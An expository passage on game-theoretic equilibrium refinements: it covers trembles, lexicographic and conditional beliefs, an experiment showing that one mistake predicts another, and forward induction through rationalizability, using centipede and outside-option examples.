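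*Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) gives an example where this changes the prediction. The paper restates perfect and proper equilibrium in terms of ranked beliefs. In its example, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column at the same time.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
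| **Middle** | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| **Bottom** | (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |

Middle and Centre form a perfect equilibrium. If player 1 chooses Middle, player 2 gets 2 from either Centre or Right, so which is better depends on player 1's trembles. Player 2 gets 1 more from Centre than from Right if player 1 trembles to Top, and 1 less if player 1 trembles to Bottom. Centre is therefore better if trembles to Top are more common, and Selten's definition allows them to be.

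Myerson's proper equilibrium rules out Middle and Centre. When player 2 chooses Centre, player 1 gets 2 from Middle or Bottom but only 1 from Top. Top is the worse mistake, so it must be much rarer than Bottom, and player 2 should switch to Right. The game is symmetric, so the same argument applies to player 1. The only proper equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives each player 3.

However, proper equilibrium does not determine player 3's belief in the horse game. Myerson's rule only compares mistakes by the same player, and player 3's belief depends on which of two players is more likely to have made a mistake.

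### One mistake does not predict another

Selten assumed that a player who moves more than once trembles separately each time. He represented this with the agent normal form, which treats each information set as if it belonged to a separate agent with the player's payoffs. Ann at node 1 and Ann at node 3 are then different agents, so a slip by one is no evidence about the other.

This assumption is what allows trembles to support backward induction in Ann and Bob's centipede game. Bob needs to know *r*, the probability that Ann would pass at node 3 given that she passed at node 1. Without trembles, this was zero divided by zero. Now suppose she passes by mistake with probability ε₁ at node 1 and, independently, with probability ε₃ at node 3:

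*r* = ε₁ε₃ / ε₁ = ε₃

The probability of the first mistake cancels, so relative tremble rates don't matter here, unlike in the horse game. As the trembles disappear, *r* tends to zero, below the 1/3 that would make Bob pass, so he takes. Ann should therefore take at node 1.

Suppose instead that Ann is occasionally confused for the whole game, and that while confused she is equally likely to take or pass at each node. If she is confused with probability 1/1,000, and otherwise slips with probability 1/10,000 at each move, then

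*r* ≈ (1/1,000 × 1/4) / (1/1,000 × 1/2 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.42

Passing is now worth about 2.25 to Bob, more than the 2 he gets by taking, so he should pass. If the two probabilities are swapped, *r* is only about 0.025 and he should take. When both probabilities are very small, Bob should pass if confusion is more than four times as common as slips. Making both rarer in the same proportion doesn't change what he should do, because *r* depends on their ratio.

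If Ann expects Bob to pass, she will want to pass on purpose and take at node 3. These deliberate passes make *r* smaller, because Ann never passes again after one. The two effects balance when Ann passes without being confused about once in 4,000 games. Bob's *r* is then exactly 1/3, and he passes a third of the time, which makes passing and taking equally good for Ann. As confusion becomes rarer, so do her deliberate passes. In the limit she takes at once, as before, but Bob now behaves differently at a node that play almost never reaches.

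Correlated trembles also change the outcome in other games. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) applies them to the earlier game where Ann and Bob always receive equal payoffs and do best if neither ever stops. With separate trembles at each node, Bob expects Ann to continue at node 3, so he continues, and so does she.

Dilmé has Ann tremble between whole plans instead. Her plan to continue and then stop has probability 1/*n*, and each of her other unintended plans has probability 1/*n*². If Bob gets to move, he believes Ann will stop at node 3 with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is close to 1 when *n* is large. Continuing would probably leave him with 0, so he stops for 1. Ann therefore does better to stop at once for 2. This outcome survives as the trembles vanish, although backward induction rules it out.

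The two kinds of tremble explain a surprising move differently. A deviation is a rational player's slip if players tremble at each node, but shows that the player was not rational to begin with if they tremble between plans. Dilmé proves that trembles between plans, combined with small changes in payoffs, lead to the same outcomes as a condition that Reny proposed in 1992. Reny required players to choose optimally only at information sets that their own strategies do not rule out, because once a player has abandoned their strategy, others need not keep believing that the player is rational.

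Trembles are also assumed to be independent between players, which *Rational play in games* (Bonanno, 2021) disputes. In its example, players 1 and 2 each choose *a* or *b* without seeing the other's choice, and player 3 moves unless both choose *a*. Suppose player 3 expected both to choose *a* but has to move. When mistakes are rare and independent, two are far less likely than one, so a consistent belief gives probability zero to both players having chosen *b*. Bonanno thinks player 3 could reasonably be certain that both did, because something unobserved might have influenced them both. Stalnaker's example of two players with the same teacher makes a similar point.

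### How often people repeat a mistake

Experiments can partly settle whether one mistake predicts another, but most experimental games are unsuitable because a surprising move, such as a pass in the centipede game, may not be a mistake. In *Off-Path Beliefs*, Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026) avoided this problem by removing the opponent. They recruited 450 people in the United Kingdom through the online platform Prolific, half to make choices and half to predict them.

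The 225 people in the choice experiment first completed nine rounds in which they picked one of two balls, each marked with an amount of money, such as £0.95 and £1.05. They then completed 27 two-stage rounds, in which they saw two boxes of two balls each, chose a box, and then chose a ball from it. One randomly selected round determined their bonus. Picking the smaller amount was clearly a mistake, and so was choosing the box whose better ball was worth less. Gonçalves and colleagues call choosing the worse box an off-path move.

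The other 225 people predicted these choices, with a chance of a £3 bonus that depended on their accuracy. For each pair of boxes, they estimated how likely someone was to choose each box. They then estimated, for each box, how likely someone who had chosen it was to pick the smaller amount, even if they thought nobody would choose that box.

| | Actual choices | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
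| Picked the smaller amount in a single choice | 2.37% | 14.17% |
| Chose the worse box | 5.73% | 16.96% |
| Increase in mistakes after choosing the worse box, compared with a single choice | 10.3 points | 4.3 points |

People who had chosen the worse box picked the smaller amount about 12.7% of the time, more than five times the usual rate. This contradicts the assumption that trembles are independent. The authors illustrate that assumption with a textbook's description of an off-path move as an "extremely unlikely 'mistake' that is unlikely to occur again". The estimate is not very precise, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points from roughly 340 choices of the worse box.

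The likely cause is that some people make more mistakes than others. Most participants never picked the smaller amount. Those who picked it more often in the first nine rounds also chose the worse box more often later (a correlation of 0.64) and made more mistakes after choosing a box (0.71). Someone who has just chosen the worse box is therefore more likely to be careless. As with Ann's confusion, a surprising move is evidence about what kind of player made it.

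If Ann passed again 12.7% of the time after one mistaken pass, *r* would still be well below 1/3 and Bob should still take. However, costlier first mistakes were stronger evidence of further ones. The estimates imply a further mistake about 25% of the time after someone chose a box whose better ball was worth £1 less, and over a third of the time once the difference exceeded about £1.36, although mistakes that costly were very rare. The amounts in this experiment don't translate directly into centipede payoffs, but the estimates show that the correlation between mistakes can be strong enough to affect a decision like Bob's.

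The results also support part of Myerson's assumption. People made fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more, and the share choosing the worse box fell by about 8.7 percentage points for each additional pound at stake. This effect is much weaker than proper equilibrium requires, where the probability of a worse mistake relative to a less serious one tends to zero.

The people making predictions recognised that one mistake makes another more likely, but they underestimated how much. Gonçalves and colleagues measured this using a form of Bayes' rule in which the log odds after seeing some evidence equal the earlier log odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. They calculated that strength from the actual choices, then estimated how much of it the predictions reflected. A coefficient of 1 would mean the predictions fully reflected the evidence, and the estimate was 0.107. For choices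 of the worse box alone, it was about 0.09.

On average, people were still too pessimistic about someone who had just made a mistake. After a choice of the worse box, they predicted an error rate of about 18.5%, when the true rate was 12.7%. Their prediction was too high because they began with far too high an estimate of how often anyone makes mistakes, even though they then raised it too little.

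About 13% of those making predictions gave the worse box a probability of zero every time. Gonçalves and colleagues call them "perfection believers". When asked what someone who had chosen that box would do next, they predicted no more mistakes than in a single choice. Like Bob, they had to form a belief after an event they had ruled out. They answered as backward induction assumes Bob would, but their answer was wrong for this population. Participants who gave the worse box an average probability between 5% and 10% expected noticeably more mistakes to follow.

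Under Selten's definition, Ann at node 1 must allow for the chance that she will slip at node 3. In quasi-perfect equilibrium, the subject of *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019), players allow for other people's trembles but not their own. In the experiment, people chose the worse box more often when its smaller amount was relatively high, which would limit their loss if they later picked the wrong ball. Fear of their own mistakes would justify this only if they expected to make one more than a sixth of the time, but the error rate in single choices was at most 4.44% for any pair of amounts. An AI agent's own trembles also matter, since it may really take every action occasionally, as in exploration, or only imagine doing so, as in COEDT.

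### Trembles as a test of robustness

A defender of trembles can reply that they were never meant to describe people. Dilmé emphasises a result of Kreps and Wilson's that supports this view. A combination of strategies is a sequential equilibrium exactly when it is the limit of Nash equilibria of similar games, which have slightly different payoffs and a small probability of mistakes. Anyone who applies game theory will get the payoffs slightly wrong and cannot rule out rare mistakes, so a prediction is fragile if no similar game has an equilibrium close to it. That fragility is a good reason to reject the prediction even if nobody ever makes a mistake. On this view, the down equilibrium in the horse game fails because it depends on player 2 never having to move.

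The experiment does not count against using trembles to test robustness. Such a test requires only that some pattern of small mistakes supports the prediction, regardless of how often people choose the wrong box or whether the same people do it twice.

But the defence doesn't explain why the mistakes in the similar games should be independent. A game in which Ann is very occasionally confused is as close to the original as one in which she very occasionally slips, and Dilmé's example shows that the choice between them can decide which outcomes survive. If theorists use the test because they can't observe small departures from their assumptions, they should include the departures that are likely to occur. The experiment suggests that lasting differences in how careful people are cause many of their mistakes, even in very simple choices. Some of this may be because online participants weren't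 paying attention, and the correlation could be weaker among people concentrating on a game with more at stake.

The experiment doesn't help player 3 in the horse game work out which of two people made a mistake, and it doesn't show whether different players' mistakes are independent. It also can't show what Bob would conclude if he suspected that Ann had passed on purpose, because nobody in the experiment had an opponent whose response could make the worse box the better choice.

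## Lexicographic and conditional beliefs: ranking the events that have probability zero

With trembles, Bob has a belief about node 3 because he was never quite certain what Ann would do at node 1. He could instead be certain that she will take, while keeping another belief in reserve in case she doesn't. Stalnaker's models already represent such reserve beliefs by ranking the possibilities a player has excluded. Lexicographic and conditional probabilities add numbers to this ranking, so players can calculate expected utilities after a surprise.

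A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of probability distributions over the same possible states. To choose between two actions, a player compares their expected utilities under the first distribution, the primary belief. If these are equal, the player uses the secondary belief, and so on down the list. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

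Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a woman betting on a die that might come to rest on one of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners. Her beliefs are:

| | Each face | Each edge | Each corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary belief | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Secondary belief | 0 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Tertiary belief | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

Bet A pays *v* dollars if the die lands on face 1. Bet B pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. If her utility equals the money she wins, A is worth *v*/6 under her primary belief and B is worth 1/6, so she chooses A if *v* is above 1 and B if *v* is below 1. If *v* is exactly 1, she uses her secondary belief to break the tie. Under that belief A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so she chooses B.

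No value of *v* makes her indifferent. Someone who gave the edges a total probability of 1/1,000 would be indifferent when *v* was about 1.006, and someone who ignored the edges would be when *v* was 1. She takes the edges into account, but would not give up any expected winnings on the faces for them.

### The axiom that has to go

The Archimedean axiom of standard expected utility theory rules out these preferences. Suppose someone prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*. According to the axiom, a lottery between *x* and *z* is better than *y* if the chance of *x* is high enough, and worse than *y* if it is low enough. The woman with the die violates this when *v* is 1. She prefers B to A, and A to no bet. But if there is any chance, however small, that the bookmaker will cancel B, then B is worth less than 1/6 under her primary belief and she switches to A.

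Blume and colleagues keep the axiom only for acts that have the same results in every state but one. They also require her to rank prizes the same way in every state, however unlikely. If she prefers $1 to nothing when the die lands on a face, she must also prefer it when the die lands on a corner. She therefore needs the tertiary belief, because without it a bet on the corners would be worthless to her at every level. A list has full support if it gives every state positive probability at some level.

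To condition on an event, the player deletes every distribution that gives the event probability zero and applies Bayes' rule to the rest, keeping them in order. If the woman learns that the die did not land on a face, she drops her primary belief and gives each edge a probability of 1/12, and her belief about the corners becomes secondary.

Bob can do the same. Suppose his primary belief is that Ann will take at once, and his secondary belief assigns probability 3/4 to her passing and then taking, and 1/4 to her passing twice. If she passes, he drops the primary belief, so *r*, the probability that she will pass again, is 1/4. Passing is then worth 1.75 to him and taking is worth 2, so he takes.

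He can also reach this decision before the game starts. Planning to take and planning to pass give him the same expected payoff under his primary belief, but planning to take gives him a higher one under his secondary belief.

Full support also ensures admissibility, which means that players never choose a weakly dominated strategy, one for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. The alternative is at least as good at every level of the list, and strictly better at the highest level that gives positive probability to a state where it does better. In Osborne's example, a reserve belief that the first player might go left is enough to rule out the second player's threat to answer with (0, 0).

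### Conditional probabilities without a prior

A conditional probability system contains a separate probability distribution for every possible piece of evidence, including evidence that the player is certain will not appear. Each distribution gives its own evidence probability 1, and the chain rule connects them. If *A* is part of *B* and *B* is part of *C*, then

P(*A* | *C*) = P(*A* | *B*) × P(*B* | *C*)

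When P(*B* | *C*) is positive, dividing both sides of the chain rule by it gives Bayes' rule. When it is zero, both sides are zero and the chain rule does not restrict P(*A* | *B*). Before the roll, the woman can therefore give the edges probability zero and still hold any belief about which edge is most likely if the die misses the faces. The chain rule still applies after the surprise. If she would then consider all the edges equally likely, she must give two particular edges a probability of 1/2 each on learning that the die landed on one of those two.

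Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, credits Alfréd Rényi and Ákos Császár with developing such systems in the 1950s and Roger Myerson with introducing them into game theory in 1986. With finitely many states, each conditional system corresponds to exactly one lexicographic list in which every state has positive probability at a single level, as in the die example. The first distribution on the list is the player's belief before any evidence, and each later one is the player's belief conditional on the states that have probability zero in all the earlier ones. Conversely, the player's belief given some evidence is the first distribution on the list that gives the evidence positive probability, conditioned on that evidence.

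The two descriptions contain the same beliefs but can lead to different choices. Suppose someone offers the woman a free ticket that pays $1 if the die lands on an edge. She accepts if she uses her whole list, but if she uses only the distribution for the evidence she has, as in Myerson's theory, the ticket is worth nothing before the roll and she is indifferent. Myerson's theory therefore does not guarantee admissibility. Neither does sequential equilibrium, because its players use their reserve beliefs only after something has contradicted their earlier ones.

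Lexicographic lists can also express beliefs that conditional systems cannot, because the same state may appear at several levels. Blume and colleagues give the example of a coin that could land on heads, tails or its edge. The primary belief gives heads and tails 1/2 each, and the secondary belief gives heads and the edge 1/2 each, perhaps because the person faintly suspects that someone has rigged the toss. A person with these beliefs would rather win $1 on heads than on tails. A conditional system can only give heads and tails equal probability, which leaves no reason for the preference.

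Such overlaps are sometimes necessary for an equilibrium. In a game from the companion paper by Blume and colleagues, player 1 chooses each of two rows half the time, and player 2 chooses each of two columns half the time but never a third. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if the two rows tie at every level of player 1's list of beliefs. If the secondary belief covered only the unused column, one row would be strictly better. To restore the tie, the secondary belief must also include one of the two columns that the primary belief already covers.

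### Infinitesimal probabilities

Another approach is to replace the list with a single distribution that includes infinitesimals. A positive infinitesimal, ε, is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The woman could give each face a weight of 1/6, each edge ε/12 and each corner ε²/8, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Bayes' rule now works for every event. Given that the die missed the faces, the probability of a particular edge is

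(ε/12) / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (12(1 + ε))

This is infinitely close to 1/12. Blume and colleagues prove that such infinitesimal probabilities represent the same preferences as lists with full support.

Hammond argues that game theory needs infinitesimals to combine independent beliefs. The ordinary probabilities of two independent events determine the probability of both, which is their product. Two independent conditional systems don't determine a combined system in this way. In Selten's horse, suppose player 3 is certain that players 1 and 2 will both go across, and has a separate conditional system for each of them. If player 3 then has to move, one of them must have gone down. Each system gives that player's move down probability zero, but the two systems don't determine which player is more likely to have made it.

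Infinitesimals let player 3 compare how unlikely the two moves were. Player 3 should go right if player 1 goes down with probability ε² and player 2 with probability ε, and left if both probabilities are ε, just as with the two sequences of trembles. But player 3 still has no better reason to choose ε² over ε than to choose one sequence of trembles over another.

### Perfect and proper equilibrium without mistakes

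Blume and colleagues use ranked beliefs to define perfect and proper equilibrium without supposing that anyone makes a mistake. In their lexicographic Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy and a ranked list of beliefs about the other players' strategies. The first belief on each list is correct, and it gives positive probability only to actions that are best for the other players given their own lists.

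These conditions alone allow every Nash equilibrium, because they place no restrictions on the lower levels. In two-player games, requiring full support leaves exactly the perfect equilibria. The proper equilibria are those that also satisfy respect for preferences, which requires a player to consider an opponent's action infinitely less likely than any action that is better for the opponent.

The earlier three-by-three game shows the difference. Player 1 can be certain that player 2 will choose Centre and still rank Left above Right. Middle and Bottom both give player 1 a payoff of 2 against Centre, but Middle gives 1 against Left and Bottom gives 0, so player 1 chooses Middle. By the same reasoning, player 2 can be certain of Middle, rank Top above Bottom, and choose Centre. Middle and Centre form a perfect equilibrium in which each player is certain of what the other will do.

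However, player 2's ranking does not respect player 1's preferences. Top is worse for player 1 than Bottom, so player 2 should rank Bottom higher. Player 2 would then switch to Right, as in the version with trembles, so the equilibrium is not proper.

Ranked beliefs and trembles lead to the same equilibria because we can convert each into the other. Mixing a little of the secondary belief and much less of the tertiary belief into the primary one produces a distribution with small trembles, which can then shrink to zero. Conversely, any sequence of trembles has a subsequence made up of such mixtures.

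The interpretation is different, though, because a secondary belief can be about something other than slips. Bob's could be that Ann is bluffing or has misunderstood the payoffs. Gonçalves and colleagues found that one mistake predicts another. Bob can build that correlation into his secondary belief, so the finding is no objection to ranked beliefs as such, but it does count against any theory that requires him to leave the correlation out.

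### What the lower levels should contain

The axioms imply that Bob has a secondary belief but do not determine what it is. If he thinks that Ann, having already passed, is equally likely to take or pass at node 3, then *r* is 1/2 and he should pass. This belief satisfies the axioms, and so does the one that gave an *r* of 1/4. In the market-entry game, the incumbent's implausible belief that nine out of ten entrants are weak also satisfies the axioms as a secondary belief.

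Respect for preferences would determine Bob's choice. If Ann is certain that he will take, both ways of passing give her 0. But her reserve belief, that he might pass, favours taking at node 3, which would give her 3 instead of 2. She therefore prefers "pass, then take" to "pass twice", and Bob must consider it infinitely more likely, so *r* is zero and he takes. But this condition assumes that someone who has just made a bad move will still avoid a worse one, and the backward induction paradox casts doubt on that assumption.

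With three or more players, the restatement of perfect and proper equilibrium needs two further conditions. Any two players must have the same ranked beliefs about a third, and each player must treat the others' actions as independent. Several definitions of independence are equivalent for ordinary probabilities, but Blume and colleagues show that they differ in strength for ranked beliefs. The weakest requires independence only in the primary belief. A stronger one requires that learning one player's action never changes how someone ranks bets on another's. The strongest requires an equivalent distribution with infinitesimal probabilities that is exactly the product of separate distributions for each player.

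Myerson supplied an example that separates the two stronger definitions. Retold with two people who can each act normally, make a small mistake or make a serious one, the probabilities are:

| | Second person normal | Small mistake | Serious mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First person normal** | the remainder | ε | 2ε² |
| **Small mistake** | ε | ε² | ε³ |
| **Serious mistake** | ε² | ε³ | ε⁴ |

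Whatever the first person does, the second person's serious mistake is infinitely less likely than their small one, which is infinitely less likely than normal behaviour. Learning what the first person did therefore never changes anyone's preferences between bets on what the second person does. But the two people's actions are not strictly independent, because the serious mistake has a probability of about 2ε² if the first person acted normally and about ε² if the first person made a small mistake.

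This difference can affect predictions. According to Blume and colleagues, the example can be turned into a game with an equilibrium that meets every condition for being proper except that its beliefs satisfy only the weaker definition. Perfect and proper equilibrium both depend on the strongest definition, but Blume and colleagues doubt that it is entirely convincing as a requirement on rational preferences.

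### A limit on assuming that everyone is rational

Reserve beliefs also help with a problem that Larry Samuelson raised in 1992. If rational players avoid weakly dominated strategies, Ann must not rule out any of Bob's strategies. But if she believes Bob is rational, it seems she must rule out his irrational ones. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler resolve the conflict in *Admissibility in Games* (2008) by using a weaker notion than certainty, called assumption. Ann assumes a claim if she considers it infinitely more likely than its negation. In the finite case, this means she gives the claim probability 1 at every level of her list down to some point, and probability 0 at every level below it.

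The implications of this depend on which types of player the model includes. A type specifies a player's beliefs about the other player's strategy and type. In the centipede game, passing twice is never rational for Ann, because it is weakly dominated by passing and then taking. Passing and then taking is rational for a type of Ann that expects Bob to pass. If the model includes such a type and Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must rank "pass, then take" above "pass twice", so he takes at node 2. If the only type of Ann in the model is certain that Bob will take, both ways of passing are irrational for her, and Bob can rank them in either order.

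Brandenburger and colleagues call a model complete if it includes types with every possible full-support list of beliefs and at least one type that rules something out. If the players in a complete model are rational, assume that the others are rational, assume that the others assume this too, and so on for *m* steps, they can choose exactly the strategies that survive *m* + 1 rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. In Ann and Bob's game, three rounds are enough. The first deletes Ann's plan to pass twice, the second deletes Bob's plan to pass, and the third deletes Ann's plan to pass and then take.

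It would be natural to continue the sequence for ever and require common assumption of rationality. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that no state of the model can satisfy this requirement if three conditions hold:

- The model is complete.
- It is continuous, meaning roughly that similar types have similar beliefs.
- At least one player's own choice can make a difference to that player's payoff.

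The reason is that players' lists are finite. Each further step excludes some types that satisfied all the previous steps, and Ann must consider the excluded types infinitely less likely than those that remain. She needs another level in her list for each step, and eventually she reaches her primary belief, which has no level above it. Brandenburger and colleagues suspect that infinite lists that begin with a primary belief would not help, but they leave the question open.

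In any particular finite game, the deletions stop after finitely many rounds, so a finite number of assumptions is enough and the result does not seriously limit predictions. The difficulty is finding one condition that works for all finite games. Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, take the result to suggest that players need prior knowledge of each other to justify repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies.

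Later work makes that interpretation less convincing. In *Common Assumption of Rationality*, Keisler and Lee (2011) found complete models in which common assumption of rationality is possible, so the impossibility depends on continuity. They also showed that each of these models has the same types and beliefs as some complete continuous model, where the earlier theorem applies. The impossibility therefore seems to come from how the model defines closeness between types, not from what the players know about each other.

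### Linking beliefs after different surprises

A player who could be surprised in several ways needs a belief for each, and theorists disagree about how consistent these beliefs should be with one another. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021) compare three rules in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*. The weakest, forward consistency, requires players to follow Bayes' rule as they move along a path through the game, but lets them form new beliefs from scratch after a surprise.

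In the main example, Isa goes left or right while Joe decides whether to quit or continue. Isa is certain that Joe will quit, but he continues. Under forward consistency, her new belief about what he will do next can depend on whether she went left or right, even though she learns the same thing about him either way. An intermediate rule, standard consistency, forbids this by requiring a player to hold the same beliefs whenever she has the same information about the others.

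Complete consistency is an even stronger condition, which requires all of a player's beliefs to come from a single conditional probability system that covers every event, including those the player could never observe in the game. Suppose Joe can choose *a*, *b*, *c* or *t*, and Isa is certain that he will choose *t*. Depending on her own move, she might learn that he chose one of *a* and *b*, one of *b* and *c*, or one of *a* and *c*. The weaker rules allow her to think *a* more likely than *b* in the first case, *b* more likely than *c* in the second, and *c* more likely than *a* in the third. Complete consistency rules this out, because no single belief about *a*, *b* and *c* could produce all three judgements. In two-player games, complete consistency is equivalent to requiring that a player's beliefs be limits of beliefs under trembles.

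Battigalli and colleagues show that the choice between these rules usually makes no difference to predictions. They prove this for three versions of rationalizability, a family of methods that repeatedly remove strategies that no suitable belief would justify. The versions differ in their assumptions about what players believe after a surprise, and for one of them the proof covers only games in which everyone observes all past moves.

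This is because whether a plan is optimal depends only on the player's beliefs at points the plan allows play to reach. If Isa goes right, what she would have believed about Joe after going left does not affect whether her later choices are optimal. Forward consistency already imposes all the restrictions that matter along the paths her plan allows, and she can always fill in her other beliefs in a completely consistent way.

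The rules can give different predictions if the theorist adds assumptions about particular beliefs after a surprise. In a version of the example where both players always get the same payoff, suppose Isa has gone right and Joe has unexpectedly continued. She can stop, for a payoff of 4, or let Joe make a final choice between payoffs of 8 and 0. Suppose the theorist also assumes that, if she had gone left, Joe's decision to continue would have made her certain that he would later choose the move that leads to 8 after she goes right. Under standard consistency, she must believe the same after going right, so she lets him choose. Under forward consistency, she can expect the opposite and stop. Joe quits at the start under both rules, so the predictions differ only in what Isa would do at a point that play never reaches.

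None of these rules helps Bob decide what to expect from Ann. They require his new belief to agree with what he would believe when deciding after a different surprise, but he moves only once in the centipede game. Even complete consistency allows every value of *r* from 0 to 1.

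## Rationalizability: looking for a reason behind a surprising move

The rules for conditional beliefs allow Bob to expect anything of Ann after she passes. He could narrow his expectations by asking why she passed. Forward induction means interpreting a surprising past move as part of a rational plan and using that plan to predict later moves. Its most developed form grew out of rationalizability, a theory that game theorists first applied to games in which everyone moves at once.

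### Choices that some belief can justify

Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced rationalizability in separate papers in 1984. As Battigalli explains in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games* (1997), they doubted that people who play a game once, without talking beforehand, will predict each other correctly, as Nash equilibrium requires. They assumed only that the players know the game, that each maximises expected payoff given some belief about the others, and that all this is common knowledge. Rationalizable strategies are those left after repeatedly removing every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining strategies.

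In this example, Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column at the same time:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 1) |

Right is never Bob's best choice, because Centre gives him 1 more in both rows. Bottom makes sense for Ann only if Bob might choose Right. Once she rules that out, she chooses Top, which gives her 1 more than Bottom in each of the other columns. Bob can work this out, so he chooses Left. Top and Left are the only rationalizable strategies.

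In two-player games, the procedure gives the same result as repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative, possibly a random mixture of strategies, is better whatever the other player does. Every strategy in a Nash equilibrium survives, but others often survive too.

The procedure works less well when players can see earlier moves. Suppose Ann can enter or stay out, and staying out gives her and Bob 2 each. If she enters, they each choose East or West without seeing the other's choice. They both want to match, but Ann prefers East and Bob prefers West.

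| | Bob: East | Bob: West |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays out** | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| **Ann enters, East** | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Ann enters, West** | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |

Ordinary rationalizability removes only Ann's plan to enter and go West, because it gives her at most 1 and staying out gives her 2. Bob's plan to go West survives because, if he is certain that Ann will stay out, he expects 2 whatever he plans. Ann can therefore expect Bob to go West, and so stay out.

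But Bob can't use that belief to choose between East and West, because he chooses only if Ann has entered. Pearce therefore defined extensive-form rationalizability, which some authors call strong rationalizability. It requires a strategy to be optimal at every information set that the strategy allows play to reach, given a belief that fits what has happened so far.

### Believing for as long as possible

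Pearce's definition was hard to interpret, and Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, worked out what players would have to believe for it to hold. Their central idea is strong belief. A player strongly believes a claim if they are certain of it at every node that does not contradict it. In terms of conditional probabilities, a player strongly believes *E* if

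P(*E* | *h*) = 1 at every information set *h* where *E* could still be true.

Suppose Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational. Entering is rational for her only if she then goes East and thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that he will too. So if she enters, he is certain that she is going East to try to get 3. He goes East as well, because matching her gives him 1 and going West would give him 0. If Ann expects him to reason like this, she enters.

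Extensive-form rationalizability reaches this result in three rounds, each of which adds an assumption:

| Round | Added assumption | Strategy removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both players are rational | Ann's plan to enter and go West |
| 2 | Each strongly believes that the other is rational | Bob's plan to go West |
| 3 | Each strongly believes that the other satisfies rounds 1 and 2 | Ann's plan to stay out |

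More generally, let *R*₁ be the claim that everyone is rational, and let SB(*E*) mean that each player strongly believes the part of *E* that concerns the others. Each later claim adds one more layer:

*R*ₘ₊₁ = *R*ₘ and SB(*R*ₘ)

If every *R*ₘ holds, there is rationality and common strong belief in rationality. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that players can then choose exactly the extensive-form rationalizable strategies in a complete model, which includes every conditional belief the players could hold about each other's strategies and beliefs. Rationality and common strong belief in rationality can always hold in their complete models, whereas common assumption of rationality is impossible in some complete models. The players do not need an ever-longer list of beliefs, because they do not have to rank the possibilities they exclude.

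The result depends on Bob still believing that Ann is rational after she enters. If he would drop that belief once she entered, Ann could stay out and Bob could plan to go West, even if both were rational and had common certainty of each other's rationality at the start. As in the centipede game, certainty at the start does not determine what he would believe after a surprising move.

The argument depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. Ann would still enter if matching on East were worth 2.01 to her instead of 3, because she is certain that Bob will go East. *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino, 2023) develops an elimination procedure for games where the theorist knows only these rankings, and shows that the procedure captures forward induction in such games.

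### Keeping the best explanation available

Besides strongly believing that Ann is rational, Bob might think that she expects him to be rational, that she expects him to believe in her rationality, and so on. A surprising move may contradict these beliefs taken together without showing which one is false. Under Battigalli's best rationalization principle, a surprised player should keep believing in the highest level of rationality that is consistent with what has happened.

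In the three-move centipede game, the procedure again takes three rounds:

1. Passing twice is never rational for Ann.
2. Passing once can be rational if she expects Bob to pass. If Bob sees her pass, he must therefore be certain that she will take at node 3, so he takes at node 2.
3. Ann foresees this and takes at node 1.

Before the game, Bob believes that Ann is rational and that she can predict his reply, so he expects her to take at once. If she passes, he can't keep both beliefs. He still believes that she is rational and explains her pass as a wrong guess about his reply. This is consistent with Reny's proof that rationality cannot still be common belief at node 2, because Bob no longer thinks that Ann shares all his beliefs.

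Battigalli says that extensive-form rationalizability requires both more and less than common knowledge of rationality. Players must agree on a hierarchy of hypotheses to fall back on, but they need not have common knowledge of the whole theory after every surprise.

The hierarchy has to be set up carefully, because strongly believing a combined claim is different from strongly believing each of its parts. In the outside-option game, consider the claims that Ann is rational and that she expects Bob to go West. If she enters, either claim could be true, but not both. Bob therefore can't strongly believe each claim separately, because after her entry he would have to be certain of both. He can strongly believe the single claim that both are true. Her entry refutes that claim, so strong belief no longer restricts what he thinks, and he may even decide that she is irrational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi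 avoid contradictions by nesting the levels, so that Bob always gives up the most demanding one first.

One might object that Ann could still bluff in the centipede game by pretending to be irrational. Battigalli considers this objection for a similar game and replies that the hierarchy rules out such bluffs. Ann knows that Bob prefers any explanation in which she is rational, so she expects the bluff to fail. This shows that the theory is consistent, but not that Bob ought to revise his beliefs in this way. Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that the principle makes strong assumptions about how players revise their beliefs, and they do not present it as the correct form of forward induction.

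### Reading the same entry as a slip

Trembles allow the opposite prediction in the outside-option game. Suppose Ann intends to stay out but would go West if she ended up in the coordination game, and Bob intends to go West. If trembles at different moves are independent, Bob learns nothing from an accidental entry about what Ann will do next. He still expects her to go West, so he does too, for a payoff of almost 3. Ann would get only about 1 by entering, so she stays out.

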